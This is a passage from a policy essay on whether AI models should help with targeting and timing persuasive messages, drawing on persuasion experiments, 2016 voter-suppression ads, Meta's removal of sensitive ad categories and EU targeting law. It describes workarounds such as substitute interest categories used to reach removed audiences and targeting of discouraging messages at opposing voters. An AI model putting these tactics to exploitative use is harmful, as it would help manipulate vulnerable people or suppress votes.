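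The researchers in this experiment chose which finished ad each person should see, but did not rewrite ads for particular viewers. OpenAI's help article forbids campaigns to ask ChatGPT for this kind of individual targeting. The experiment is therefore the most direct evidence on OpenAI's rule, and partly supports it, since the choice of ad did add persuasion. But a campaign could get the whole benefit by sorting its voters by party, which hardly takes an assistant. The trial on 23,000 people was harder to obtain. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) also relied on test data, from people randomly shown one of five anti-Biden ads, to train a model of who responds to which ad.

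Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, looked at personality instead. In each of four studies, between 440 and 804 British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten political ads on a five-point scale and answered questions about their openness to experience, the tendency to seek out new things rather than prefer the familiar. With real Facebook ads, ratings fell by 0.07 or 0.08 for each standard deviation of mismatch between the ad and the reader. With ads rewritten by ChatGPT, they fell by 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.02 to 0.04. With ads rewritten by GPT-3, the drop was about 0.01 and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

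These effects are small, and the design overstates them. It compares ads that fit the reader better or worse, but doesn't compare targeted ads with the best general ad. People also only rated the ads, and they might find an ad persuasive without changing their own opinion.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's personalised messages were significantly more influential than its non-personalised ones. The seven sub-studies had 1,788 participants in total, averaging about 255 each, so they are better evidence that personalisation helps than of how much it helps.

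Telling people that an ad targets them may not help much. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, added pop-up warnings to personality-matched ads in three studies, and the ads kept a persuasive advantage. This weakens the case for one alternative to a refusal rule, allowing microtargeting but requiring a label.

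### Tailoring in conversation

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can respond to its reader. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people spend about ten minutes debating an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms. The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant, and some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

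People facing GPT-4 with personal data about them had 81.2% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than people facing a human without such data (confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of facing GPT-4 instead of a human. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. The paper also calls the importance of personalisation a consensus.

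GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by 21.9% over a human, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dividing one result by the other suggests that personal data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. That comparison just reached significance (P = 0.04), with about 150 people in each group. Small studies that barely reach significance tend to overestimate effects, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

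A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect from targeting. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers tested three ways of using personal information. The simplest was to give the model the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They also trained models on conversations labelled with such information, and trained a separate model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

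On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method added more than one point in any experiment. Other changes had larger effects. Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message added 2.94 points with GPT-4o and 3.60 with GPT-4.5. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

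The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A content rule requiring accuracy would therefore restrict methods that contribute more to persuasion than personal data does.

### Experiments with newer models

The models in most of these studies are now obsolete. Hackenburg and Margetts used the July 2023 version of GPT-4, and Simchon and colleagues used a February 2023 version of ChatGPT. Newer models might be better at tailoring messages to people, so information about the audience might add more to the persuasiveness of their messages.

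The closest replication published in 2026, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), compared general, correctly personalised and wrongly personalised appeals for cancer charities, written by people or by GPT-4.5. It divided Americans into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity, and let them give away some of a ten-cent bonus. In the first experiment, with 658 people, wrong personalisation made appeals less effective. In the second, with 642, personalisation made them more effective. These results are consistent with a modest effect that shows up somewhat differently in two similar experiments. But the stakes were tiny, and GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025.

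Political persuasion tests of newer models have mostly used general instructions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 19,145 people. One part of the study compared chatbots with a video on immigration of the type a real campaign used. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. The chatbots were told either simply to persuade or to use information.

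Newer models have therefore raised the standard that a tailored message has to beat. These experiments don't show whether the benefit of tailoring has also grown. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still described the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding an advantage and other large ones finding little added value over strong general prompts.

### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison explains part of the disagreement. Studies that compare a matched message with a mismatched one tend to find a benefit from targeting, partly because a mismatched message can do worse than a general one. The general message also varies in quality. Hackenburg and Margetts's "best message" was GPT-4's untested attempt at one, while Tappin and colleagues chose theirs by testing messages in trials, as real campaigns increasingly do. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt,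 Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such trials by 51 American campaigns, which tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people.

How much targeting adds also depends on the kind of data used. A model given only the fact that somebody is a 50-year-old Methodist electrician has little basis for predicting which argument for NATO would move him. Tappin and colleagues had records of how thousands of similar people had responded to each ad. Campaign staff who rely on guesses may do no better than GPT-4. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that young, highly political staffers mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters.

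People also reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. If someone tells a chatbot that she opposes a new railway because of her farm, that reason is more useful for persuading her than her age and party would be. This may be why giving the chatbot personal information in advance added so little in the British experiments. Such information may have helped GPT-4 more in Salvi and colleagues' experiment because participants argued an assigned side, which could hide what they really thought.

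### Choosing whom to contact

Nearly all of these experiments test which message works best on people who are already in the study. A campaign first has to decide whether to contact a person at all. That decision is central to individual targeting, and experiments on tailoring can't measure its value because they assign contact at random.

One recent study suggests that targeting may matter a good deal. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. In their second experiment, the conversations increased signing by 19.7 percentage points. The choice of strategy made a fairly small difference, with increases ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 points across the eight they tried. The conversations changed opinions mainly among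 people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who did.

A campaign that wants signatures should therefore contact a different group from one that wants to change minds, even if both use the same chatbot. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. The participants were also paid to talk to a chatbot, and the researchers think getting people's attention may be the main obstacle outside a survey.

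In the petition study, the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Nearly all the tailoring experiments measured opinions or ratings, so they may overstate or understate how much tailoring helps a campaign win votes.

Field experiments in American general elections have mostly found that campaign contact changes hardly any votes. Campaigns have persuaded voters in some unusual races, where the opposing candidate held very unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. These races are some evidence that choosing an audience helps, though the opponent's unpopular positions probably helped too.

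### Choosing whom to discourage

A campaign can also gain by contacting people it hopes will stay at home. One example is the true text about a three-hour wait to vote, which Anthropic's current policy probably allows. None of the tailoring experiments tested this tactic, presumably because it would be wrong to try it on real voters.

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) studied the ads that about 13,500 Americans saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The participants agreed to use an app that recorded the ads, and a data firm matched the participants to official voting records. The researchers classed 59,771 Facebook ads as voter suppression. Non-White people in mostly non-White counties of battleground states received a disproportionate share of these ads.

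Among people who saw at least one such ad, 65.89% voted, compared with 67.75% of otherwise similar people who saw none. In the most heavily targeted group, the gap was 17.3 points. The researchers adjusted for 35 characteristics, such as income, party and past voting, because the study was not a randomised experiment. They acknowledge that such methods can't establish cause as firmly as a trial can.

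The study is good evidence that somebody targeted these ads by race and place, but weaker evidence of how many people they kept from voting. In the study's own checks, turnout among people who saw the ads did not differ significantly from turnout among people who saw no political ads, or among those who saw only other political ads. The estimate of about 4.7 million lost votes applies the 1.86-point gap to roughly the whole voting-age population, many of whom never saw the ads.

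A content rule would have caught some of these ads. One advertiser posed as Hillary Clinton's campaign and falsely told people they could avoid the line and vote from home. But the count also includes calls for a boycott, ads for third-party candidates and attacks on a candidate from the voter's own side, all of which can express sincere opinions. A rule based only on targeting would block a Green candidate who wanted to reach disappointed Democrats. When a Russian operation posed as a Black American group and urged Black voters to stay at home, the combination showed its purpose more clearly than the message or the audience alone. The operation found those voters with Facebook's ready-made interest categories, such as "Martin Luther King, Jr."

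### How quickly persuasion fades

Timing matters to a campaign because opinions can drift back before people vote. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. That is quite durable for a conversation of about nine minutes, but a campaign could still lose more than half of its effect by starting a month too early.

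Field experiments have found persuasion mainly when campaigns contact voters long before election day and the effect is measured immediately, and that effect then decays. The decay seems to favour contact in the last few days before an election, but by the final week voters have heard a great deal from both sides and may be harder to persuade. The best date could therefore lie somewhere in between, and these studies don't identify it. Campaigns also know the election date without an assistant's help.

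### An illustration with 10,000 contacts

A simple calculation shows why results about tailoring can't settle the question of targeting. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a campaign can afford to contact 10,000 people, and a general message changes the minds of 4% of an ordinary audience.

| How the campaign uses its 10,000 contacts | Share who change their minds | People |
|---|---|---|
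| General message to an ordinary audience | 4% | 400 |
| Tailored messages to the same audience | 5% | 500 |
| General message, sent only to people twice as persuadable | 8% | 800 |

Tailoring gains the campaign 100 people, and choosing a better audience gains it 400 with the same message. The last row assumes that the campaign can identify persuadable people perfectly, which nobody can. But if only a quarter of the people on its list were twice as persuadable and the rest responded at the ordinary 4%, the campaign would still persuade 500 people, the same number as with tailoring.

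Timing can matter just as much in this example. If the effect faded as it did with GPT-4o, only 144 to 168 of the 400 people persuaded by a general message sent a month early would still be persuaded on election day.

The calculation doesn't show that audience selection beats tailoring in real campaigns. Parties already know who their supporters are and who skipped the last election, so an assistant might add little to the lists they have. To find out, a researcher would have to send the same honest message to three groups, one picked by an assistant, one taken from an ordinary party list and one picked at random, and compare the results.

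### What this means for a separate rule

Companies have weak evidence for banning political tailoring on the grounds that it is unusually persuasive. The largest study estimated that tailoring adds less than half a point, while the same models can change opinions by about ten points without any personal data. Refusing to tailor would therefore leave almost all of the models' persuasive power available. A company might still object that tailoring invades privacy, or that voters can't hold a candidate to promises they never see, but these experiments didn't measure either harm.

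The experiments also don't show that targeting is harmless, because they leave out the choice of audience. The 0.43-point figure is therefore not a reason to let an assistant pick 8,000 opposing voters for a discouraging text.

Supporters of a ban can reply that small effects decide close elections. Donald Trump won Michigan in 2016 by about 0.23 percentage points, and Simchon and colleagues estimate that matching ads to personality would persuade an additional 2,490 people in every 100,000. But "persuaded" in that estimate means rating an ad above the midpoint of a scale, which is much less than switching a vote, and opponents can tailor their messages too. If an extra half point could swing Michigan, the much larger effect of a general message could as well. The argument therefore supports limits on AI campaigning as a whole at least as well as it supports a rule about targeting.

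The other reply, that an average can hide a few very susceptible people, is harder to answer. A mean shift of 0.43 points could come from everyone moving slightly, or from 1% of people moving by 43 points and the rest not moving at all. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than younger people, though this could be a coincidence, since they checked several traits. But they also excluded anyone who failed their attention checks, as survey researchers commonly do, and confused or exhausted people are more likely to fail. We therefore learn least from these experiments about the people whom vulnerability selection would pick out. That is a reason to be careful when a user asks to target such people, but a weak reason to refuse a candidate who wants to send her housing leaflet to renters.

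## Marketing and public health work that needs the same help

A candidate who sends her housing leaflet to renters is doing what shops and clinics routinely do: dividing people into groups, deciding how to reach each group, and picking a date. If a rule against helping with targeting applied beyond politics, it would mostly affect this kind of work. The harm it did would therefore depend on how much good the work does and whether an assistant can tell it apart from the heating-grant firm's mailing.

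### From a customer list to a send date

Two invented examples are a nursery that sells fruit trees and a county health department that wants more people to get flu shots. The nursery has a spreadsheet of 2,400 past customers and can sell young trees only during a few winter months. The department has records for 90,000 residents and expects its vaccine in September.

| Step | Nursery | Health department | What an assistant can do |
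|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Separates people who bought trees from people who bought only bedding plants | Separates people over 65, parents of small children, and anyone who skipped last year's vaccination | Sort the records and suggest groups |
| Audience | Picks the 700 tree buyers | Starts with the 11,000 people over 65 who skipped last year | Return the list of names |
| Channel | Email, plus a card in the allotment society's hut | Texts, letters for people without a mobile phone, and Facebook ads in areas with few replies | Compare past response rates and costs |
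| Schedule | Two weeks before the trees arrive, with a reminder on the last weekend | When the vaccine arrives, with a reminder before each local clinic | Draft the calendar, or send the messages itself |
| Correction | Drops anyone who has already bought | Drops anyone already vaccinated | Update the list every day |

All of this is targeting or timing help, and the assistant could do it without writing a word of the messages.

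Published health campaigns work in much the same way. *Social Media for Public Health*, a framework for such campaigns, suggests choosing audiences by age, language, zip code, or interests such as "smoking." Choosing by language matters most for reaching immigrants and refugees, as it does with voter information.

The choice of channel can make a large difference to how often people click on a health ad. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (Gaysynsky, Heley and Chou, 2022) describes a Canadian campaign about weight gain in pregnancy. Its Google ads, which appeared when people searched for the subject, had a click rate of 5.80%, compared with 1.88% for its Facebook ads, which were aimed at women aged 18 to 44 with an interest in pregnancy. People who search for a subject probably click more because they already want to know about it.

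Researchers also choose when to run their ads. *Social media recruitment enhances participant diversity in dermatology clinical trial* describes an acne study that advertised to women within about 40 km of each clinic. The ads usually ran from Friday to midday on Monday, when they attracted more traffic.

### Assistants with access to advertising accounts

Assistants could once only advise on these steps, unless a programmer connected them to other software. Advertising platforms have now built these connections themselves, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic launched in 2024 for linking AI models to outside tools. PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* reports that Google released an MCP server for its advertising system in October 2025 and that Amazon began a closed test of its own in November. Meta followed on 29 April 2026 with connectors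 that let assistants create and edit whole campaigns, according to PPC Land's *Meta opens ads MCP to any app, cutting integration code to zero*.

Any developer can now build on Meta's connection. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) lists what an AI agent can do through it, including creating, updating and deleting custom audiences. These are groups that an advertiser defines, often from its own customer records. The nursery's owner could ask an agent to advertise apple trees to people like her best customers and to stop after spending £300. If the agent refused, she would lose the campaign as well as the advice.

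Meta lets account owners give an agent access to performance data without letting it change budgets or campaigns, or require approval for changes. These controls protect an advertiser from its own agent, but they don't protect the public from the advertiser, because the advertiser sets them.

An agent has one advantage over a chat assistant in spotting abuse. If it runs the heating-grant firm's whole campaign, it handles the audience, the ad, the schedule and the link to the payment page together, so it has much better evidence of what the firm is doing.

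### What health campaigns have achieved

*Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (Breza, Stanford and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of Facebook ads during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 20-second videos, doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home for the holidays. The ads reached about 12 million people from 14 to 29 November 2020, around Thanksgiving, and 23 million from 17 to 31 December.

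The researchers randomly chose which zip codes got the ads. The ads ran in three-quarters of the zip codes in half of the counties, and in a quarter of the zip codes in the other half. During the three days before each holiday, people in the heavily covered counties reduced their travel by about one percentage point more than people in the other counties, measured against February 2020 (confidence interval 0.37 to 1.62). They were no more likely to stay at home on the holiday. In the two weeks starting five days after each holiday, new infections were 3.5% lower in zip codes with the ads than in those without (confidence interval 0.7% to 6.2%).

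That effect is small but useful for a video that hardly anyone finished. Users watched at least 15 seconds of it less than 2% of the times it appeared.

The trial is good evidence that the campaign worked, but it doesn't measure the value of targeting, because the audience was every Facebook user in the chosen zip codes. It didn't compare dates either, though a request to stay home for Thanksgiving has to arrive before people leave.

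The researchers did make one choice based on politics. Before Christmas, they dropped 60 rural counties that had voted heavily for Donald Trump, because some hostile comments at Thanksgiving made them worry that the ads would backfire there. A rule against selecting people by political leaning would have blocked this precaution. It may have been a mistake, since the effects did not differ significantly between Republican and Democratic counties, and the people left out may have missed a benefit. Even so, a health department has to be free to make this sort of judgement.

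Flu vaccination is a simpler case. *A guide to megastudies* describes a trial by behavioural scientist Katherine Milkman's team and the pharmacies of Walmart, an American retail chain. The team randomly assigned nearly 700,000 patients to one of 22 text-message conditions or to no message. Patients got the texts in September 2020, and the team counted vaccinations until December. All 22 conditions led to significantly more vaccinations than no message. Texting in September gives patients the whole autumn to get vaccinated, but a comparison with no message can't show whether texting in October would have worked as well.

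*Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders* (Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues, 2022) reports a related trial with 11,188 patients, which tested a text saying that a flu shot "has been reserved for you." The text raised vaccination rates compared with no message, but not significantly compared with a text saying that shots were available. Sending a text seems to have mattered more than this change of wording. An assistant that polished the wording but refused to help choose recipients and dates would have helped with the less important part.

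### Help sent at a vulnerable moment

Some health programmes deliberately look for times when people are vulnerable. A just-in-time adaptive intervention uses data about a person, usually from a phone or wearable device, to decide when to offer support and what kind. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* defines three states that guide this decision. A person is in a "state of vulnerability" when they are susceptible to a bad health outcome, a "state of opportunity" when they are susceptible to a good change, and a "state of receptivity" when they are able or willing to take in the support and use it. The programme tries to send support when someone is receptive and also in at least one of the other two states.

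This is vulnerability selection for the recipient's benefit. A gambling-support app might look for the same signs of heavy losses as a bookmaker does.

HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, is a benign example. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes its first trial, in which 37 adults wore activity trackers for 42 days. Up to five times a day, at times the user had chosen, the app randomly either suggested some activity or sent nothing. It never sent a suggestion if the user was already walking. Researchers could then compare what the same person did after a prompt and without one. This design tests the effect of a prompt at a particular moment, which the phishing and political experiments did not test. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a year-long successor that also prompted people to break up long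 periods of sitting.

*A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* describes a trial with people closer to acute vulnerability. When participants with depressive symptoms showed signs of distress, an app prompted them to seek support from other people. Their negative mood, stress, loneliness and rumination fell further after these prompts than at comparable moments when the app withheld the prompt. These differences suggest a benefit, but the paper calls them descriptive, so they are weaker evidence than a statistically significant effect. An assistant that refused to help anyone find distressed people would have refused to help build this app.

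### Facebook's research on teenagers' moods

In May 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a confidential Facebook document containing research the company had shared with an advertiser. The Conversation's *Protecting young people's privacy as Facebook claims it can identify their anxieties* says that the document covered 6.4 million young people and that Facebook claimed in it to be able to tell when they felt "stressed," "useless" or "a failure." According to IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals*, some were as young as 14, and the 23-page document referred to "moments when young people need a confidence boost."

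Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* called the article's premise misleading. The company said it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state," and that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It added that the data were anonymous and aggregated and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads, but it admitted that the research had skipped the company's normal review process.

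Eight years later, US Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the company, now called Meta, that this statement appeared misleading. Grassley (2025) quoted internal messages in which Joel Kaplan, then a vice president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or mood. Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied that this was correct, "unfortunately." Grassley also repeated an allegation by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former employee, that when a teenage girl deleted a selfie, advertisers would target her with ads for beauty products and weight-loss supplements. The internal messages do not prove that the company targeted people by mood.

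Even if Facebook's reply were entirely true, a problem would remain. The document also described a weekly pattern, quoted by the marketing publication WARC: "Monday-Thursday is about building confidence; the weekend is for broadcasting achievements." A company selling diet pills could follow that pattern and advertise to all 18-year-olds on Mondays, using an ordinary schedule and no mood-detection tool or individual data.

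An Australian mental health trial targeted a similar audience for a much better purpose. *Recruiting Young People for Digital Mental Health Research* describes ads for university students aged 18 to 40 whose listed interests included the support services Beyond Blue and Lifeline. Many of those students had probably felt like failures at some point. The ads led to a page that explained the study and linked to a screening survey. A rule that stopped the diet-pill company from seeking out unhappy young people would probably have stopped this trial too.

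### Meta's removal of sensitive categories

Meta has tried a blunt targeting rule on a very large scale. Its advertising system infers users' interests from what they do online, and advertisers pick interests from a menu. In *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022*, Chen (2021) announced that the company would remove options related to health, race or ethnicity, political affiliation, religion and sexual orientation. Examples included "Chemotherapy," "Jewish holidays" and "LGBT culture." Most existing campaigns could keep using the old options until 17 March 2022. The rule applied regardless of what an ad said or who had paid for it, so cancer charities and sellers of fake cures both lost the "Chemotherapy" option.

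There was a good case for the change. Meta cited people's expectations about how advertisers reach them, and the concerns of civil rights experts and policymakers about abuse. Gaysynsky and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which about 74% of Facebook users did not know the company kept such information for advertisers, and 51% were uncomfortable with it. Targeting also creates a privacy problem that an honest message cannot fix. If a clinic advertises only to people interested in chemotherapy, it learns something about the health of everyone who clicks.

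The Electronic Privacy Information Center argued in *Facebook to Limit Ad Targeting for 'Sensitive' Characteristics* (2021) that Facebook's change fell well short of fixing the practice of targeting ads with personal data.

People who recruit patients for medical research expected Facebook's advertising restrictions to hurt recruitment. CenterWatch's *With Facebook Advertising Restrictions on the Way, Patient Recruitment Could Suffer* pointed out that recruiters could no longer target people who interacted with breast cancer awareness groups.

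Hanna, Saleh and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching Populations at Risk for HIV Through Targeted Facebook Advertisements*, used Facebook's planning tool in April 2021 to simulate HIV testing ads for men with interests such as "same-sex marriage" and "LGBT community." The tool estimated an audience of 16 million Americans. The researchers estimated that many small local campaigns would cost an average of $19.45 in advertising per new HIV diagnosis, and they warned that removing such interests as targeting options might hinder outreach.

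That figure is probably too optimistic. It is based on 11% of the people who click going on to get tested, which is the average rate at which people who click on healthcare ads do what the advertiser wants. Filling in a form is much easier than taking an HIV test. But even a cost ten times higher would look cheap for finding an undiagnosed infection.

Some researchers got around the removal easily. The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022) found close substitutes for many of the missing options. Meta had removed "BET," a television network with a largely Black audience, but left "BET Hip Hop Awards," whose audience overlapped with BET's by 99%. A medical device company used "Sugar substitute" to advertise an insulin pen. SMASH Labs, which recruits gay and bisexual men for health studies, switched from "LGBT culture" to "RuPaul's Drag Race."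 Its recruitment stayed steady, though its consultant Daniel Carr complained that the change had made the work more complicated without achieving anything. Meta removed several of these substitutes after The Markup asked about them.

Others let Meta's software find the audience. *The Influence of Social Media Interactions and Behaviors on Depressive Symptoms* describes a study that recruited LGBTQ+ young adults in February and March 2022. The researchers published some ads, then built a lookalike audience from the first 1,000 to 5,000 people who clicked. As in the housing case, this tool can select for a trait that nobody has named.

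It was harder to find a substitute category for reaching drug users. *Challenging the Continued Usefulness of Social Media Recruitment for Surveys* describes a survey of people in the New York area who use opioids. Meta offered no options related to drug use, so the researchers could target ads only by area, age and sex. Their first ad drew more than 1,000 automated responses within an hour. The ad mentioned payment, so the missing categories didn't cause the fraud, but they left the researchers advertising to the whole city to reach a small group.

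A broad audience can have advantages. *Nominal Versus Realized Costs of Recruiting and Retaining a National Sample*, which reports on a study of teenagers in sexual minorities, predicts higher costs and more ineligible volunteers after the change, but suggests that samples may become more inclusive because they will no longer depend on a platform's guesses about who belongs to which group.

In November 2023, under pressure from European regulators, Meta introduced a later, stricter rule that stopped advertisers in the European Union from reaching anyone under 18. *Randomized controlled trial on feedback-informed internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with depression* (Philips, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Swedish trial had planned to enrol 240 people aged 15 to 19 but had only 35 after a year. In an earlier trial with the same recruitment strategy, 996 teenagers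 registered over three semesters and 272 took part. In 2024, only 138 registered. In each trial, about a quarter of those who registered took part, so the problem was too few teenagers hearing about the study or wanting to join it.

Philips and colleagues mainly blame the advertising rules, but those can't be the whole explanation. Influencers' posts, which the rules did not stop, also brought in fewer people than before, and by 2024 several universities and companies were offering teenagers free online treatment. The researchers argued to Meta that information about a study isn't advertising, but they got contradictory answers for months and never got permission. They had a good argument for an exception but couldn't reach anyone able to grant it.

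The removal in 2022 therefore seems to have done less harm to health research than recruiters feared, and less good than Meta hoped, because advertisers could find substitutes for the removed interests. If SMASH Labs could replace "LGBT culture" with a television programme, so could anyone who wanted to exploit gay men. An AI assistant is well suited to finding such substitutes, so a rule that only stopped it from using certain words would fail in the same way. Unlike a menu of interests, however, an assistant can ask what the audience is for.

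### What separates the uses

Suppose a charity that offers free debt advice gives an assistant a file of tenants and asks it to find everyone who has missed two rent payments and schedule a text to them before the next rent day. A payday lender, which makes small, short-term loans at high interest, could make the same request and get the same list. The differences to look for are whose interest the message serves, whether the sender is open about who it is, whether the tenants agreed to this use of their data, whether they can refuse, and whether the sender is using the missed payments to find people who need help or people it can exploit.

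The charity seems to serve tenants' interests better because its advice is free. But a tenant who needs £200 to repair the car she drives to work may be better off with an expensive loan today than with an appointment in three weeks. And some advisers who advertise free help earn fees by steering people into repayment plans. The assistant would learn more by asking what a tenant would pay if she accepted the offer than by asking whether the sender is a charity.

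Facebook's rule against age discrimination in ads for credit cards and loans helps people whom a lender leaves out, but it doesn't protect tenants whom a payday lender targets because they are desperate. The Markup's *Facebook Pledges to Remove Discriminatory Credit and Loan Ads* (2021) reported that four companies had targeted financial products at particular age groups despite the rule.

Requiring senders to identify themselves rules out fewer harmful campaigns than one might expect. The clinicians in the holiday videos gave their names and institutions, but a payday lender will also put its name on every text because it wants the business. Some good senders also have to be discreet. A refuge for abused women may not want its name to appear on a phone that a violent husband checks. It seems enough for the recipient to learn who is contacting her before she hands over any money or information.

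Consent matters more as the data become more personal. Breza and colleagues did not ask permission from the millions of Facebook users they reached, and it is hard to object, because they used no individual data and chose people only by where they lived. Missed rent is much more private. Yet the lender may well have consent on record, if its customers once ticked a box, while the charity got its file from a landlord whose tenants never consented. An assistant that looked only at consent would then help the lender and refuse the charity. The assistant could instead suggest that the landlord send the charity's text to the tenants, so that no tenant's data change hands.

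*Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention*, a small study of older adults with cognitive decline, offers a good model for the right to refuse. When a chatbot detected that someone needed encouragement, it asked whether they felt able and willing to do an activity later that day. It suggested one, such as a 30-minute walk, only if they said yes. The payday lender's customers can also refuse, but that right means less at eleven at night, when rent is due in the morning and every other source of help is closed.

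A programme that waits for people to agree before prompting them could miss moments of distress. The depression trial may have detected some that participants did not themselves see as a reason to seek support. With advertising, by contrast, people may get no chance to refuse until the harm is done. Gaysynsky and colleagues give the example of a woman who has just had a miscarriage and sees ads about healthy pregnancy. The sender means well and the information is true, but she may not know how to stop the ads. An assistant scheduling such a campaign could at least suggest a way to opt out.

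The trait used for targeting usually doesn't show the last difference, between need and weakness. In *Facebook Recruitment Using Zip Codes to Improve Diversity in Health Research*, Pechmann, Phillips and colleagues (2020) tried to recruit more Black and Hispanic smokers for a study of quitting. They ranked zip codes by the share of households in each group, then by how much households spent on cigarettes. A tobacco company could use the same ranking to find its best customers. Heavy spending on cigarettes shows both that people need help to quit and that they find cigarettes hard to resist.

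It helps to imagine that each recipient had a week to think and a sensible friend to ask. The quit-smoking study and the debt charity would lose few people, and might gain some. The heating-grant firm would lose nearly everyone, because the friend would find the free form. The payday lender remains a hard case, since some tenants would still take the loan and others would find cheaper credit. An assistant could reasonably help the lender if the text states the total cost and goes out several days before the rent is due. If the lender insists on sending it the night before, that is some evidence that it wants the list to reach tenants who have no time to look for alternatives.

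## European Union rules on who may be targeted

Three European Union laws restrict how audiences may be targeted, and all three can apply even when the message is true. A regulation on political advertising limits how campaigns use personal data to choose recipients. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, bans some advertising based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The AI Act bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities.

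### Political advertising

*Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Under Article 2, it "shall not affect the content of political advertisements," so a party can break it with an honest ad.

The regulation defines targeting techniques as ways of using personal data to address an ad only to particular people or groups, or to exclude them, which was the concern in the American housing case. Ad-delivery techniques are automated methods that use personal data to increase an ad's circulation, reach or visibility, such as Meta's delivery system, which was also part of the housing case.

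Both definitions depend on personal data. A party that buys space in a pensioners' magazine has chosen old people as its audience, but it isn't targeting them in the legal sense.

Article 18 restricts the use of personal data to target and deliver political advertising online. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, must have collected it from the person concerned. That person must have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent. The controller may not use "special categories" of data to profile people, even with consent. These categories include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. According to the preamble, renaming a category makes no difference. A campaign that guesses people's religion from their shopping is using special category data even if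 it guesses wrong.

The same article bans targeting anyone the controller knows "with reasonable certainty" to be at least a year under voting age. Where the voting age is 18, this seems to protect people until about their seventeenth birthday, presumably so that parties can approach those who will soon have a vote. Parties may also send newsletters to their members, former members and subscribers without meeting the consent conditions, but they lose this exemption if they use personal data to select among them. For example, a party can use the exemption to email all its members about pensions, but not to email only the older ones.

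Suppose the county board candidate with 5,000 voters and a pile of doorstep notes were running in Europe and wanted to match voters to online ads. She would fail nearly every condition in Article 18, because she took the names from a register, nobody gave explicit consent, and notes about what voters care about probably reveal political opinions. Article 18 covers only online advertising, so it wouldn't apply if she printed six leaflets and mailed them, though general data protection law still would. An assistant would sort the voters the same way in both cases, so it would have to ask how the messages will be sent to know whether Article 18 applies.

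The regulation handles ballot notices better than Anthropic's old clause did. It excludes official messages that are strictly about how to take part in an election, so an election office can tell voters about a missing signature. Parties have no such exception, and their messages count as political advertising unless they are purely private or commercial. The sender therefore determines whether a ballot notice is covered, which OpenAI's reference to "implied" advocacy leaves unclear. The regulation also covers the true message about a three-hour wait, at least if a party sends it online only to its opponent's likely supporters, because selecting them requires profiling people by political opinion.

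The rules cover timing in much less detail. The preamble warns that campaigns can exploit vulnerabilities by showing ads "at specific moments and in specific places," when people are sensitive to a certain message. No article bans choosing such a moment. Advertisers and publishers only have to disclose the period in which an ad runs.

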